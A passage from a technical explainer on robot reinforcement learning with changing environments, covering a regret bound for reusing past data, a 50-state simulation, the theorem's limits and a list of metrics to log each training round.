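leaving out logarithms and a small extra term. Here $v$ is a lower limit on how often the data include any given state and action, and $\kappa\ge1$ measures how strongly a policy can concentrate on a few of them. The term $1/K$ is the cost of starting without data and fades over time. The term $1/B$ is the cost of limited memory, and $\kappa\theta$ is the cost of change, which remains.

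With 50 states and $\eta=0.005$, $\theta$ is 0.125. If $\kappa=1$ and the learner keeps data from 200 periods, the bracket eventually falls to 0.13. It stays at about 1 if the learner starts afresh in every period, so reusing data can reduce the bound to roughly 36% of its value without reuse. Keeping data from more than about $1/\eta$ periods helps little further.

Maity and colleagues simulated a problem with 50 states and four actions. When one reward and one set of transition probabilities changed between periods, their method's shortfall over the last 40 periods was 65.2% lower than with a single history length for the whole model. When four of each changed, it was 28.2% lower. A learner that kept all its data did worse and worse as periods accumulated. RECAP also trains on all its data for a task, which is sensible while the task stays the same but risky if the cardboard changes.

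The theorem assumes that every state and action keeps appearing in the data whatever the learner does, so it leaves out the problem of exploration. It also requires updates within each period. If the policy stays fixed for a whole period, it can't respond to a change at the start until the period is over. With $K$ fixed policies and a change at every boundary, each policy would be based on the previous environment.

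### What to log each round

An operator running such a loop can catch the problems in these studies by recording a few quantities after every round:

- Success rate and completions per hour, separately. For RECAP's boxes, one rose in the first round while the other fell.
- Successes and failures for each starting condition. Filtering can hide that almost all the successes come from the easy cases.
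- The share of real failures that the world model predicts as successes. In VLAW this was 11 out of 20 before the model trained on the robot's own attempts.
- Successes without human help, the number of interventions and the supervisor's total time. Five minutes of data can take 40 minutes to collect, and corrections make it hard to tell what the policy learned by itself.
- The model from which training started and the batches it used. Amin and colleagues restarted from the pretrained model to avoid drift, and without this record nobody can trace a decline to its source.
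- The results of the same action in old and new data. If they no longer agree, the old records may be making the next policy worse.
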